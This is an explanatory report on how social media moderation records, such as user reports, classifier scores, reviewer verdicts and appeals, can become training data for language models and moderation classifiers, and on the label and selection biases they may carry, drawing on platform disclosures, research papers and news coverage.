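# Social media moderation data as training data for language models, and the biases it can carry

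## How a reported post becomes training data

Content moderation means checking what people post online against a platform's rules and the law, and acting on posts that break them. Platforms may remove posts, put them behind warnings, rank them lower in feeds or suspend their authors. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms must file a short statement of reasons for their moderation decisions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* received 3.8 billion of these statements from 367 platforms over six months of 2026. Many of them concern unsafe products and consumer information rather than speech. Software alone made 43% of the decisions.

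Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous collections of text, much of which people wrote on websites and forums. Moderation can affect which text a model learns from. Engineers train software on moderators' past decisions, and some use such software to choose the text a language model is trained on. Posts that moderators removed may also be missing from the collections. So if moderators misjudge some groups of speakers more often than others, a model could pick up the same error, though it is hard to show whether this happens in practice.

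### One post, from report to record

In an invented example, a woman arguing about immigration on a social media platform replies to a stranger: "You called my family parasites. You should be ashamed." Someone who sides with the stranger reports her reply and picks "hate speech" from a menu.

A user's report flags a post as a possible rule violation, not a confirmed one. Few users send reports. Bluesky (2026), a social network with about 41 million users, counted 9.97 million reports in 2025 from 1.24 million people, roughly 3% of its users. Software also flags posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stated in 2024 that its systems detect and remove most violating posts before anyone reports them.

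Next, software scores the reply. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that uses the prediction to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. The invented reply scores a middling 0.58 out of 1 because it contains the word "parasites" and little else typical of hate speech. It joins a queue for human review that software sorts. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, posts that could cause offline harm and violations that are spreading fast come first.

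A reviewer now checks the reply against a written rule, which on this platform forbids comparing people to vermin or parasites. The reviewer sees the word and removes the post without opening the thread above it. Context often determines whether a post breaks a rule. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a racial slur, which can be hate speech or self-empowerment depending on who uses it. Some reviewers are volunteers. *Investigating Moderation Challenges to Combating Hate and Harassment* (Tabassum, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) cites Reddit's count of 167.2 million removals in the first half of 2023, 49.5% of them made by the volunteers who run its communities.

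Increasingly, there may be no human reviewer at this step. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital-rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) describe automation as a permanent part of how platforms govern speech. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people still write the policies, train the models and make the hardest decisions. Bluesky has kept more of the work for people. A person reviews reports of harassment and hate speech, according to its *2025 Transparency Report Overview*.

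The woman appeals. EU law gives her at least six months to complain, according to Prighter's reprint of the statute, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A second reviewer reads the whole thread, sees that she was repeating an insult to condemn it, and restores the post.

The platform keeps the text, reports, verdicts, rule, action and appeal as a moderation record. Real records are similar. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* (2026), which documents Bluesky's moderation tool, lists the type of report, the reporter's comment, the labels, the policy and severity behind a takedown, the moderators' notes, and whether each step was automated or manual. Several of these fields could be used as training data.

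| Field | In the invented record | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The woman's reply | The input that a model reads |
| Reason for report | Hate speech | A weak label, or a way to pick posts for labelling |
| Software's score | 0.58 | A target for a new model that imitates the old one |
| First verdict | Violates the rules | The answer the model should give |
| Rule cited | Comparison to parasites | A more detailed answer |
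| Reviewer's note | "Dehumanising language" | An explanation to imitate |
| Result of appeal | Restored | A correction to the answer |

A text and a verdict are enough for a training example. The verdict becomes an abuse label, which marks the text as hateful, toxic or otherwise violating, and which the model should learn to reproduce. But this record contains two contradictory verdicts. A model will learn that the reply is hateful if an engineer exports the first decision, and that it isn't if the engineer waits for the appeal. If the woman hadn't appealed, the record would contain only the wrong verdict.

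Meta is unusually open about using these verdicts to train its moderation software. "Every time reviewers make a decision, we use that information to train our technology," it wrote in 2024. Companies and researchers also pay people to label text for abuse, so some labels never pass through a moderation queue. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos* describes expert reviewers who train for about two months and then produce several hundred labels a week.

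The public records are much less useful for training. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the form that platforms fill in for the DSA database, has fields for the restriction, its legal or contractual ground, the source of the complaint and the degree of automation, but none for the text of the post. Billions of public statements are therefore not enough to train a model to recognise hate speech, though a platform that still has the posts can use its own records to do so.

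### How the models learn

Training a language model begins with pretraining. Engineers assemble a huge body of text, called a corpus, and the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to mark the text as good or bad, and the resulting model can continue abusive text as readily as any other. Fine-tuning comes next and uses far fewer examples. Each pairs an input with the output the developers want, such as a question with a helpful answer or, for moderation, a post with its verdict. Developers also have people pick the better of two answers to the same request, then train the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wisniak (2025) points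 out in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* that moderators can also take part by giving feedback on a model's verdicts about posts.

A classifier only sorts inputs into categories. A toxicity classifier, of which Google's Perspective API is the best-known example, scores a text by how abusive people are likely to find it. The score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold and a rule, such as "flag every post that scores at least 0.5". A false positive is an acceptable post that the system flags, and a false negative is an abusive post that it doesn't flag. The woman's reply, at 0.58, is a false positive under a threshold of 0.5 but is not flagged under a threshold of 0.6. Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

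A strict threshold can make a moderation system miss harmful posts. Bluesky's published rules label an image as self-harm only if an outside company's classifier gives it a score of 0.96 or more. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) audited the service's labels from 2025. They judged 1,000 labelled posts by hand and agreed that 83.7% were harmful, which is the system's precision. They then judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled six. The system's recall, the share of harmful posts it catches, was therefore 22.2%, though this estimate rests on only 27 posts. To find out what the software was missing, they collected 336 unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones. Annotators judged 36 of these harmful even though neither Bluesky nor a rerun of its published rules had flagged them.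 For 22 of the 36, the classifier had given a relevant score of at least 0.55, but this was below the threshold for a label. For the other 14, Bluesky's rules ignore the relevant scores.

Meta estimates in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that in December 2024, when it was removing millions of items a day, one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The company raised its thresholds for removing content, switched off some error-prone systems and in some cases required extra review. Meta reports that its mistakes in the United States fell by half within months. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose slightly over the same period, from 0.06–0.07% of what people saw to about 0.09%, and Meta attributed part of the rise to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

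Each moderation decision can become a training label. If a platform removes posts under a low threshold and nobody checks the removals, a model trained on them learns from many false positives.

### Text, verdict and absence

Moderation can affect a language model through the text of a post, the verdict on it, or the post's absence from the training data. People often treat these as the same, but they can have quite different effects.

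When a post is in a model's pretraining corpus, the model learns from the post's text, not from the moderator's decision. If the corpus includes a copy of the invented thread made before the removal, the model is trained to predict the stranger's insult and the woman's answer, and it learns a little about how people insult one another and how they respond.

To learn from a reviewer's verdict, a model needs that verdict as a label. If developers fine-tune a model on the woman's reply together with the answer "hate speech", the model becomes more likely to give that answer to similar replies, including those of other people who repeat an insult to reject it. Reddit's harassment filter, for example, learned from moderators' past actions. Wisniak notes that most moderation models learn from people's labels rather than from the text of the policy, so a model can learn a reviewer's misreading of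 a rule as if it were the rule.

Missing posts are harder to notice. If the platform deletes the reply before anyone copies it, the model never sees that example of someone answering an insult. Research collections already have such gaps. When Tabassum and colleagues built a corpus of 41,256 threads from two forums for Reddit moderators, they left out threads whose opening posts were empty, deleted or removed by moderators. Singh and colleagues could not recover the posts behind about a third of the 15.7 million labels that Bluesky had put on posts in 2025, because records had been deleted, account data was missing or servers could not be reached. Moderators did not cause all of these losses, and neither collection was built to train a chatbot, but anyone who gathers posts after the fact faces the same problem. Developers can also create gaps with a pretraining filter, a rule or classifier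 that drops text before the model learns from it. If the filter is trained on moderators' decisions, a mistaken label on one post can lead it to drop many similar posts.

The effect of a wrongly removed post therefore depends on how it is used in training. If the post was a reply to abuse, a model trained on its text would learn more about how to answer abuse, while a model trained on its label would learn to classify such replies as abuse. If deletion kept the post out of the training data, the model would learn nothing from it. A finding about one of these effects does not apply to the others.

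### An argument with three links

Showing that moderation data biases language models requires separate evidence that the labels are biased, that they reach a model, and that they change what the model produces.

Every set of labels contains mistakes, but label bias means that mistakes are more common for one group, dialect, language or viewpoint than for another. Selection bias arises because reported posts differ from unreported ones, and it can distort a set of labels even if every verdict is right. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) shows why the pattern of errors matters more than their number. The study compared human labels on 1.25 million news comments with the verdicts of Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Among comments that people had judged non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. Replies deep in a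 thread address someone more often, so Haiku's verdicts made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. According to the human labels, it fell by 0.12 points.

The paper gives a formula for this. Put in words,

measured trend = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × human-labelled trend + effect of uneven errors

where the true-positive rate is the share of toxic comments that a system flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that it flags. If errors fall evenly across the levels of a thread, the last term is zero, and a system that flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones can only shrink the trend. Creating or reversing a trend takes errors that follow the thing under study. Overall accuracy does not reveal this. On a smaller sample, with both systems flagging as many comments as people had, Haiku agreed with the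 human labels better than Google's Gemma did, and yet Haiku's trend had the wrong sign and Gemma's the right one. The result is about measurement rather than training, but it is a good reason to distrust any inference from "these labels contain errors" to "this model will be skewed".

Proof that a set of labels is biased also does not show whether they trained a model that people use. Meta's statement about reviewers' decisions is good evidence that its moderation software uses those decisions, but it is not evidence that any chatbot does. Companies may also correct labels before training on them, or use them only to test a finished model, which does not learn from them.

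A model that learned from biased labels may not show the bias, because the labels may be a tiny part of its training or later stages may outweigh them. A skewed model is not reliable evidence of biased labels either. Haiku's tendency to read "you" as hostile is well measured, but it could have come from abuse labels, from ordinary web text in which people who write "you" are often quarrelling, or from the preferences of the people who compared its answers. The cleanest test is to train two models that differ only in their labels and compare their outputs. This is expensive for a large model, and outsiders cannot do it with records that a platform keeps private.

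## Which moderation records are known to have trained models

Reddit and Meta have both said that they use moderators' decisions to train their own sites' moderation software. There is less evidence about chatbots, and most of it concerns the text of posts rather than moderators' decisions about them. No public evidence so far shows that a platform's moderation decisions were used to train a general-purpose chatbot.

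### Models that platforms train to moderate

Reddit has been the most specific about which moderation records trained its model. In March 2024, Android Authority's *Reddit will now use an AI model to fight harassment (APK teardown)* quoted help text found in a new version of the company's Android app. The text describes Reddit's harassment filter, which looks for abusive posts and comments, as using a large language model trained on content that Reddit's enforcement teams had found to break the rules, with moderators' actions as a further input. A Reddit support page, updated about a week earlier, also lists content removed by the company's internal tools as training data.

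Reddit's description is strong evidence because the company itself names the kind of model, the kind of record and the task. But the description covers only bad posts, and a classifier also needs examples of acceptable ones. Reddit doesn't explain whether a successful appeal changed a label, or how it separated removals for harassment from other removals.

The last point matters because removals on Reddit enforce two sets of rules. In a filing with the state of California covering the first half of 2024, Reddit explains that volunteer moderators enforce the rules of their own communities, called subreddits, which are "often highly specific", while employees enforce a sitewide Content Policy. A volunteer may correctly remove a picture of a dog from a forum for cats, but that removal has nothing to do with harassment. The user agreement in the same filing allows Reddit to overturn a volunteer's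 decision but does not oblige it to, so a mistaken removal can stay on record as if it were correct. Reddit's software also removes a post automatically when it detects a violation of the Content Policy with enough confidence, so some of the removals were not human decisions.

Reddit has since expanded its use of language models for moderation. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that in 2026 the company strengthened its enforcement against hate and violence in all English text on the site. Reddit says that enforcement now follows detection in less than five seconds, and that users' exposure to harmful content has fallen by more than 40%.

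In August 2026 Reddit also announced Rules Hub, which uses a language model to detect posts that break the intent of a community's rule. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), moderators write the rule, choose whether the tool only flags posts or removes them, and can test the rule on older posts before switching it on. Reddit tested the tool with moderators from more than 700 communities and does not yet consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) adds that Rules Hub and two other sets of tools, including Safety Filters, will eventually take over enforcement from Automod, Reddit's older tool for matching words and patterns.

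Rules Hub may depend on past verdicts much less than the harassment filter does, because a model given a plain-language rule can try to apply it without having seen any removals from that community. The model may still have learned about harassment from moderation records earlier, but neither account of the launch describes its training data. The 2024 description of the harassment filter may therefore not apply to the newer tools.

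Meta's statements are less specific. In 2024 it said that every reviewer's decision trains "our technology", without naming a kind of model, so the statement could refer only to older classifiers. Meta was just starting to use large language models for enforcement around that time. In January 2025 it announced that it had begun using them for a "second opinion", according to a newsroom post cited in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

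According to the same 2024 page, reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, but Meta found that many of their decisions "weren't that useful" for improving its software, because the posts were mild or obviously acceptable. Meta now sends reviewers the severe, fast-spreading and difficult cases first, partly so that the software improves faster. The review queue therefore serves partly to choose training examples, which are not typical of what people post.

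More direct evidence about language models comes from a Financial Times report of June 2026. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the newspaper found that the models Meta uses as moderators were trained partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals. The Decoder describes the training data more broadly, as past decisions by human reviewers. Both articles summarise the same Financial Times story, so they don't corroborate each other, and that story drew partly on unnamed employees.

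The difference between the summaries could matter. A model trained on appeal decisions would learn the right verdict on the invented woman's reply. But it would learn only from appealed cases, so its training data would leave out posts that were unfairly removed and never appealed.

It is also unclear which model learned from the decisions. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to Muse Spark, a general-purpose model of its own. Even if Muse Spark learned from reviewers' decisions, this might not affect the chatbots that Meta builds on it, because a company can fine-tune one copy of a model for moderation and leave the other copies unchanged.

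In its 2026 account of its newer systems, Meta says only that its experts train them, without specifying which records they use. Before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares its verdicts with those of its most experienced reviewers, but this comparison tests the system rather than training it.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a paper linked to Meta, presents a method for turning general-purpose language models into classifiers that follow a particular policy. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure rewards the model for answers that meet some standard. The paper describes classifiers that can surpass average human performance and approach the accuracy of experts. Measuring that requires a set of verdicts more trusted than the average reviewer's. Raw decisions from a moderation queue are too unreliable for this purpose,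 which is one reason to doubt that companies train their best moderation models on those decisions alone.

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at TikTok built a similar system for video, moving away from labels by human experts in stages. They first fine-tuned a model that handles both text and images on labelled examples, so that it could predict the label for a new video. They then replaced it with a model that had been further pretrained on short videos and could label them without task-specific examples. They report that the framework cut the cost of manual labelling by up to 85% in real use. This is good evidence that TikTok trains a large model on content governance labels, but weaker evidence that it trains one on moderation records, since an expert who labels videos for a dataset may not be deciding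 whether they stay online.

### The comments behind Perspective API

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used a version of Perspective API, the toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and reports that Jigsaw trained it on a private corpus of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, a type of model that detects patterns in short stretches of text. Its AUC was 0.97, which means it would score a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time.

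Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Someone applying this definition has to guess how other people would react, while a moderator checks whether a post breaks a written rule. In the invented case, the woman's "You should be ashamed" breaks no rule, but a careful rater could still decide that it might drive the stranger out of the conversation.

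Jigsaw also released labelled comments from Civil Comments, a commenting service for news sites that closed in 2017. Raters marked each comment as very toxic, toxic, not toxic or hard to say, and the comment's toxicity value is the share of raters who chose toxic or very toxic. The comments came from sites that had moderators, but the labels came from paid raters whose answers had no effect on whether a comment stayed up. The corpus behind Perspective is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how many of its labels, if any, came from newspaper moderators' decisions.

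Jigsaw calibrates the scores by adjusting the model's raw outputs until they match observed frequencies. Among comments that score 0.7, about 70% should be toxic by the standard of the labels. A comment that scores 0.9 is therefore more likely to count as toxic than one that scores 0.6. It isn't necessarily more abusive, although people often misread the scores that way.

Gehman and colleagues classed text as toxic if Perspective scored it 0.5 or higher, and they checked the tool on text unlike the comments it was trained on. Three of them judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. Agreement was 80% for 100 passages written by a language model. Gehman and colleagues also warn that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English and in text that mentions minorities.

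Perspective's scores have been used to select training data for at least one language model. Gehman and colleagues further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on web text that Perspective had scored as non-toxic, and GPT-2 then produced toxic text less often. The labelled comments used to train Perspective therefore influenced GPT-2, even though it was not trained on them in the experiment. This is better evidence than a company's general statement about its products because the researchers ran the training themselves and described it, though it concerns a research copy of a small model.

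In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, and that it will not help customers move to a replacement. It explains that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. After that date, researchers will no longer be able to score new text with Perspective, which will make many published results harder to repeat. Datasets that already contain its scores will keep them, and models trained on those datasets will keep what they learned from the scores.

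### Posts and links in bulk

Other data deals cover posts as raw text, and moderation mostly determines which posts should be left out. In early 2024, 404 Media's *Tumblr and WordPress to Sell Users' Data to Train AI Tools* reported that Automattic, which owns the blogging platforms Tumblr and WordPress.com, was about to sell data to OpenAI and the image-generator company Midjourney. 404 Media had obtained an internal post by Cyle Gage, a Tumblr product manager, about a query meant to compile all of Tumblr's public posts from 2014 to 2023.

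Gage listed the content that the query should not have collected: private posts on public blogs, private answers, unanswered questions, content from commercial partners, posts on deleted or suspended blogs, and posts marked as explicit under Tumblr's more recent standards. Gage was unsure whether the explicit posts were a serious problem. Suspension and the explicit mark are moderation decisions, and the query should have used them to exclude posts. Nothing in the leaked list suggests that Tumblr meant to supply these decisions as labels.

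An internal document by a named employee is good evidence that Tumblr compiled the posts, but it does not show that any model learned from them. 404 Media could not determine whether the data had already been sent to the two companies or whether Gage was describing a clean-up before delivery, and Automattic repeatedly ignored the outlet's detailed questions. If the suspended blogs were sent, a model could have learned from banned users' posts without learning that Tumblr had banned those users.

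404 Media's *A WordPress 'Firehose' Allows AI Companies to Buy Access* describes another way posts reached buyers, a live feed of about a million WordPress posts a day. In September 2023 WordPress.com added AI products to the list of intended customers on the feed's developer page. A company called SocialGist resold posts from WordPress and Tumblr and advertised data for training language models. After the article appeared, Automattic said it was already winding the feed down. Buyers of a live feed receive each post as soon as it appears, so if moderators later remove a post, the platform has to rely on the buyers to delete their copies. It is not known which models, if any, were trained on this feed.

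OpenAI's use of Reddit is much better documented. The company trained GPT-2 on WebText, a corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used their votes as a rough test of quality. Gehman and colleagues studied both WebText and an open replica that other researchers had built in the same way. The replica included a page only if the Reddit post linking to it had a "karma" score, based on users' votes, of at least 3. Reddit's votes are separate from its moderation decisions, but they had a similar effect here, since a few users could decide whether a page entered the training data. Gehman and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and that selecting pages by popularity on the site favours their language and views.

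They then matched the replica's pages to archived Reddit data to find where users had shared them. Some came from subreddits that Reddit had since banned or quarantined. Quarantining a subreddit restricts access to it.

| | OpenAI's WebText | Open replica |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | About 8 million | About 8 million |
| Amount of text | 40 GB | 38 GB |
| Share that Perspective scored at 0.5 or more | 4.3% | 2.1% |
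| Documents linked from banned or quarantined subreddits | At least 63,000 | At least 212,000 |

The 63,000 is a minimum because WebText has no record of its web addresses, so Gehman and colleagues could trace only the about 2.3 million documents that also appear in the replica. If the rest of WebText contained such documents at the same rate, the total would be about 220,000, but the overlapping documents may not be typical. At least 40,000 of the traced documents had been shared on r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum that was quarantined at the time of the study, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

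The documents are pages that members of those subreddits linked to, rather than posts they wrote there. Sharing a newspaper article on an extremist forum doesn't make the article extremist, and the same article may have been popular elsewhere on Reddit. On average, though, pages shared on these subreddits scored as substantially more toxic than pages from ordinary ones.

OpenAI had tried to keep some of this material out with a blocklist of sexually explicit and offensive subreddits, but WebText still contained twice the replica's share of toxic documents. The blocklist was OpenAI's own, so a platform's ban would not automatically have affected the corpus. The study is strong evidence that text linked from banned communities reached GPT-2. Some of it may also have reached GPT-3, whose training data included an expanded version of WebText. The study doesn't isolate the text's effect on either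 model.

### What moderators have said about their work

Moderators have begun to describe their work as training for AI, most recently in Barcelona. *Moderadores de Facebook y TikTok* (2026), published by the Spanish outlet El Salto on December 1, has a headline about lives destroyed and mental health sacrificed to train AI. It reports that the moderators were assured they were tracking fake news, then spent years in secrecy watching the worst material on social media. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026), published in Switzerland a few days earlier, has a similar headline and reports that nobody told the moderators what the work was for.

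Many of the people who did this work in Barcelona have since lost their jobs. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the Canadian contractor Telus laid off 2,062 workers in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta. A union calls the layoffs retaliation and has asked a court to cancel them. More than half of those laid off had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

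In Ireland, *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe* (Burne, 2026) reports a former Meta trainer's view that human reviewers remain essential as the company gives more moderation work to AI. The warning concerns how well AI moderates and does not depend on what data the AI was trained on.

Moderators can describe very well what they saw, how long they had to decide and which boxes they had to tick, but they are less likely to know how their decisions were used afterwards, particularly if nobody told them the purpose of the work. The reports from Barcelona are consistent with Meta's statement that every decision trains its technology, and Meta's statement is the stronger evidence. An engineer who exported the data, or a document listing what went into the model, would be needed to establish whether the decisions trained a chatbot as well as moderation software.

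### What data licences cover

Reddit has published more about its terms for AI companies than most platforms have. Its user agreement, which is attached to the California filing, gives the company a permanent licence to users' content, including for training AI models. Reddit can pass these rights to partners and remove a post's metadata. The clause covers what users submit but does not mention reports about a post or moderators' decisions on it.

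In May 2024 Reddit added a Public Content Policy for companies that license its data. Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reports that commercial users must make a deal with Reddit and agree, among other things, not to archive content that users have deleted. BNN Bloomberg (2024) describes an earlier $60 million licence under which Reddit's data helps Google train large language models. More recently, the journalist Klaudia Jaźwińska reported that Reddit was preparing to negotiate with Google again and wanted a price that would rise as its content became more important to AI answers.

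Reddit's policy requires partners to respect users' deletions and "any content we remove for violating our Content Policy", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*. This seems to refer to removals by Reddit under its sitewide rules, and does not obviously cover posts that volunteers remove for breaking a subreddit's own rules. Reddit's California filing says volunteers do most of the moderation in its communities. On that reading, a licensee might have to drop a post that an employee judged hateful but be free to keep one that a volunteer judged hateful, unless Reddit removes both from the data it supplies.

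Pixel Envy also doubts that the requirement can work for models that already exist, since companies will not retrain a model each time someone deletes a post. This seems right. A licensee can delete its copy of a post and exclude it from the next model's training data, but that does not change a model already trained on the post. The policy is more likely to create gaps in future training data than to remove anything from models already in use.

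The policy is much less informative about moderation records. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* lists its six main points, which include a ban on partners' access to adult media. None of the six is about reports or verdicts. Reddit may still share these records under its individual contracts, which are private. But the simplest reading is that Reddit licenses conversations to AI companies and uses its moderators' decisions for its own filters.

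The EU's public database of moderation decisions includes the platforms' reasons but not the posts. Bluesky comes closest to offering both, because outsiders can collect its posts and labels, although many of the labelled posts can no longer be retrieved.

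## What a report or a removal says about a post

A moderation record is direct evidence only of a user's objection to a post and a reviewer's decision that the post broke a rule. Whether the post actually broke a rule and whether it did harm are separate questions. An engineer who turns the record into an abuse label has to assume that the reviewer's decision was right, and often also that any post that breaks a rule is abusive.

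For a death threat, all four are usually true. In the cases below they come apart.

| Case | Did users object? | Did it break a rule? | What did reviewers decide? | Was it harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An off-topic comment in a forum | Perhaps | Yes, the forum's own rule | Remove | No |
| An acceptable post that an organised group reports | Yes, many did | No | Keep, or remove by mistake | No |
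| An abusive post that nobody reports | Unknown | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| A post that the platform restores on appeal | Usually | Probably not | Remove, then keep | Probably not |

### What a flag expresses

Someone who reports a post has few ways to explain why. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, compared the reporting tools of large platforms. The video app Vine had a single button, with no way to give a reason or withdraw the report. YouTube had menus, sub-menus and a box for up to 500 characters, but users had to choose from YouTube's list of offences. Users could not report that a post was troubling but worth keeping, or object to the rule. Menus have changed since then, but a report on Bluesky still consists of a category and a comment.

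The category a user picks when flagging a post also may not show why they flagged it. Crawford and Gillespie describe people flagging posts as a prank on a friend, to hurt a professional competitor or to get back at someone for a quarrel that began elsewhere. In one of their cases, a Facebook user posted a still of two men kissing from the British TV show *EastEnders*, and several people flagged it as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed the picture, then put it back and apologised after critics pointed out that pictures of straight couples kissing stayed up. The flags were poor evidence that the picture was graphic, though they were good evidence that some people objected to it.

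The lack of a flag is even harder to interpret. People who don't flag a post may like it, not care, think reporting is pointless, or be offended and still want it to stay up. Some may be put off by the tool itself. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) argues that platforms often design flags without enough thought for the people who rely on them.

Many abusive posts stay up and look like acceptable ones in the data. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimate that 6.25% of comments in the 97 most popular communities on Reddit broke at least one of eight widely accepted norms in 2016, and 4.28% did in 2020–21. Moderators removed only one in twenty of the violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. If an engineer treated every comment that stayed up in the later period as acceptable, roughly one in 25 of those labels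 would be wrong.

These errors would be more common for some types of abuse than for others. Park and colleagues found that moderators were most likely to act on pornography and bigotry, and least likely to act on politically inflammatory comments and on misogyny and vulgarity. A model trained on such decisions could learn to treat misogyny as more acceptable than other bigotry, even where the rules forbid both.

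### Organised reporting

A group that dislikes certain people can flag their posts in bulk. From 2007 until at least 2011, bloggers who objected to pro-Muslim videos on YouTube ran a campaign called Operation Smackdown. According to Crawford and Gillespie, the bloggers gave supporters step-by-step instructions for flagging a video under "promotes terrorism", announced each day's target on Twitter, and celebrated when YouTube removed a video. In 2012 critics accused a conservative group, Truth4Time, of coordinating flags against pro-gay groups on Facebook. One of its administrators denied this and said the group had formed because pro-gay activists were flagging its members' posts.

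Some later campaigns targeted government critics. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) announced that the company had removed a network in Vietnam for mass reporting. A Facebook official told Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, that the network had submitted "hundreds or thousands of reports" against activists and other public critics of the Vietnamese government. In 2022 Meta removed about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages in Indonesia that had worked together to falsely report people for hate speech, terrorism, bullying and impersonation, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today.

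Meta's statements are good evidence that mass reporting happens. The number of false labels it creates depends on how often reviewers wrongly remove the reported posts. Suppose a campaign reports 1,000 acceptable posts and reviewers mistakenly remove 10% of them. The campaign creates 100 false labels, all on posts by people it targeted. If an engineer uses the reports as weak labels instead of the reviewers' decisions, all 1,000 labels are false.

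### Removals that have nothing to do with abuse

Many of the rules that Reddit's volunteer moderators enforce are about things like spam, repetition and staying on topic. In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) measured how much such rules matter for training. They saved about 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits in English, German, Spanish and French as people posted them, then checked a week later which ones moderators had removed.

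The removal rate was about 1.8% in English and lower in the other languages, down to 0.23% in French. It ranged from zero to almost 22% across subreddits. The researchers read 1,238 comments, about 200 removed and 100 kept in each language, and judged whether each was offensive. About 28% of the removed comments were offensive, compared with about 20% of the kept ones. That gap is much narrower than one would want from a label for abuse, though the sample is small and gives each language equal weight, so the exact figures may not hold for English-language Reddit.

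One removed comment told Minecraft players to contact an account on Instagram for help, which was probably self-promotion. Another, in a forum for the video game Halo, expressed disappointment with a games console. Ye and colleagues suggest that moderators may have removed it for criticising a product the forum supports, though nobody recorded the reason. Sometimes the same comment is allowed in one forum and forbidden in another. For example, r/askdocs allows medical advice, but r/bodyweightfitness does not.

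Classifiers built to find offensive language are therefore bad at predicting removals. The researchers had trained one on labelled tweets. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 79 out of 100 at recognising offensive Reddit comments but only 48 at predicting what moderators would remove. Training a "toxicity" model on every removal would be the opposite mistake, because the model would learn to label harmless advertising as toxic.

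Moderators remove a much larger share of posts that start discussions than of replies. Vargo, Hopp and Masullo (2024), in *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit*, sampled 1.09 million of these posts from 100 of the most active subreddits in 2021 and 2022. Moderators had removed 23.4% of them, and the people who wrote them had deleted another 23.8%. Common themes among the moderators' removals included off-topic, low-quality and repetitive posts, copyright problems and offensive material. The researchers inferred these themes from the titles with the help of GPT-4, so they are less reliable than the moderators' own reasons would be.

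The same study tested whether abusive language predicts removal. The odds of removal were about 5.6 times as high for a post with the highest possible score for attacks on someone's identity as for a post with the lowest. Higher insult scores went with slightly lower odds. Together, the toxicity scores, votes and size of the community explained very little about which posts moderators removed.

A post can also be abusive by ordinary standards without breaking any rule. *Understanding the Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of r/RoastMe, where members willingly take part in offensive exchanges. A moderator there who leaves an insult up is applying the forum's norms correctly, but "kept" would be a misleading label for training a model to recognise insults elsewhere.

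### When reviewers change their minds

When a platform reverses a decision, an engineer can use the later verdict as the label, but that verdict sometimes depends on facts missing from the training data. Crawford and Gillespie describe a British health service video about teenage pregnancy that included simulated footage of a girl giving birth in a schoolyard. Users flagged it, and YouTube removed it as too graphic, then restored it unchanged after learning who had made it. A model trained only on the footage and the final verdict could not learn why this video was acceptable and a similar one was not.

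Moderators sometimes keep a post that breaks the rules. In 2009 YouTube kept a widely shared video of Neda, an Iranian woman shot during street protests. Its staff judged that the video broke the rules on violence but was newsworthy enough to stay up. If the record contains only "kept", a model trained on it may learn that the video followed those rules.

Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving reversals out. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) drops every Reddit comment on which moderators had taken contradictory actions. An initial look suggested that these were either comments on which people had overruled moderation software or comments on the borderline of what a community allowed. Dropping them makes the labels cleaner but removes examples of the software's known mistakes and of the hardest judgements.

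### What moderators approve

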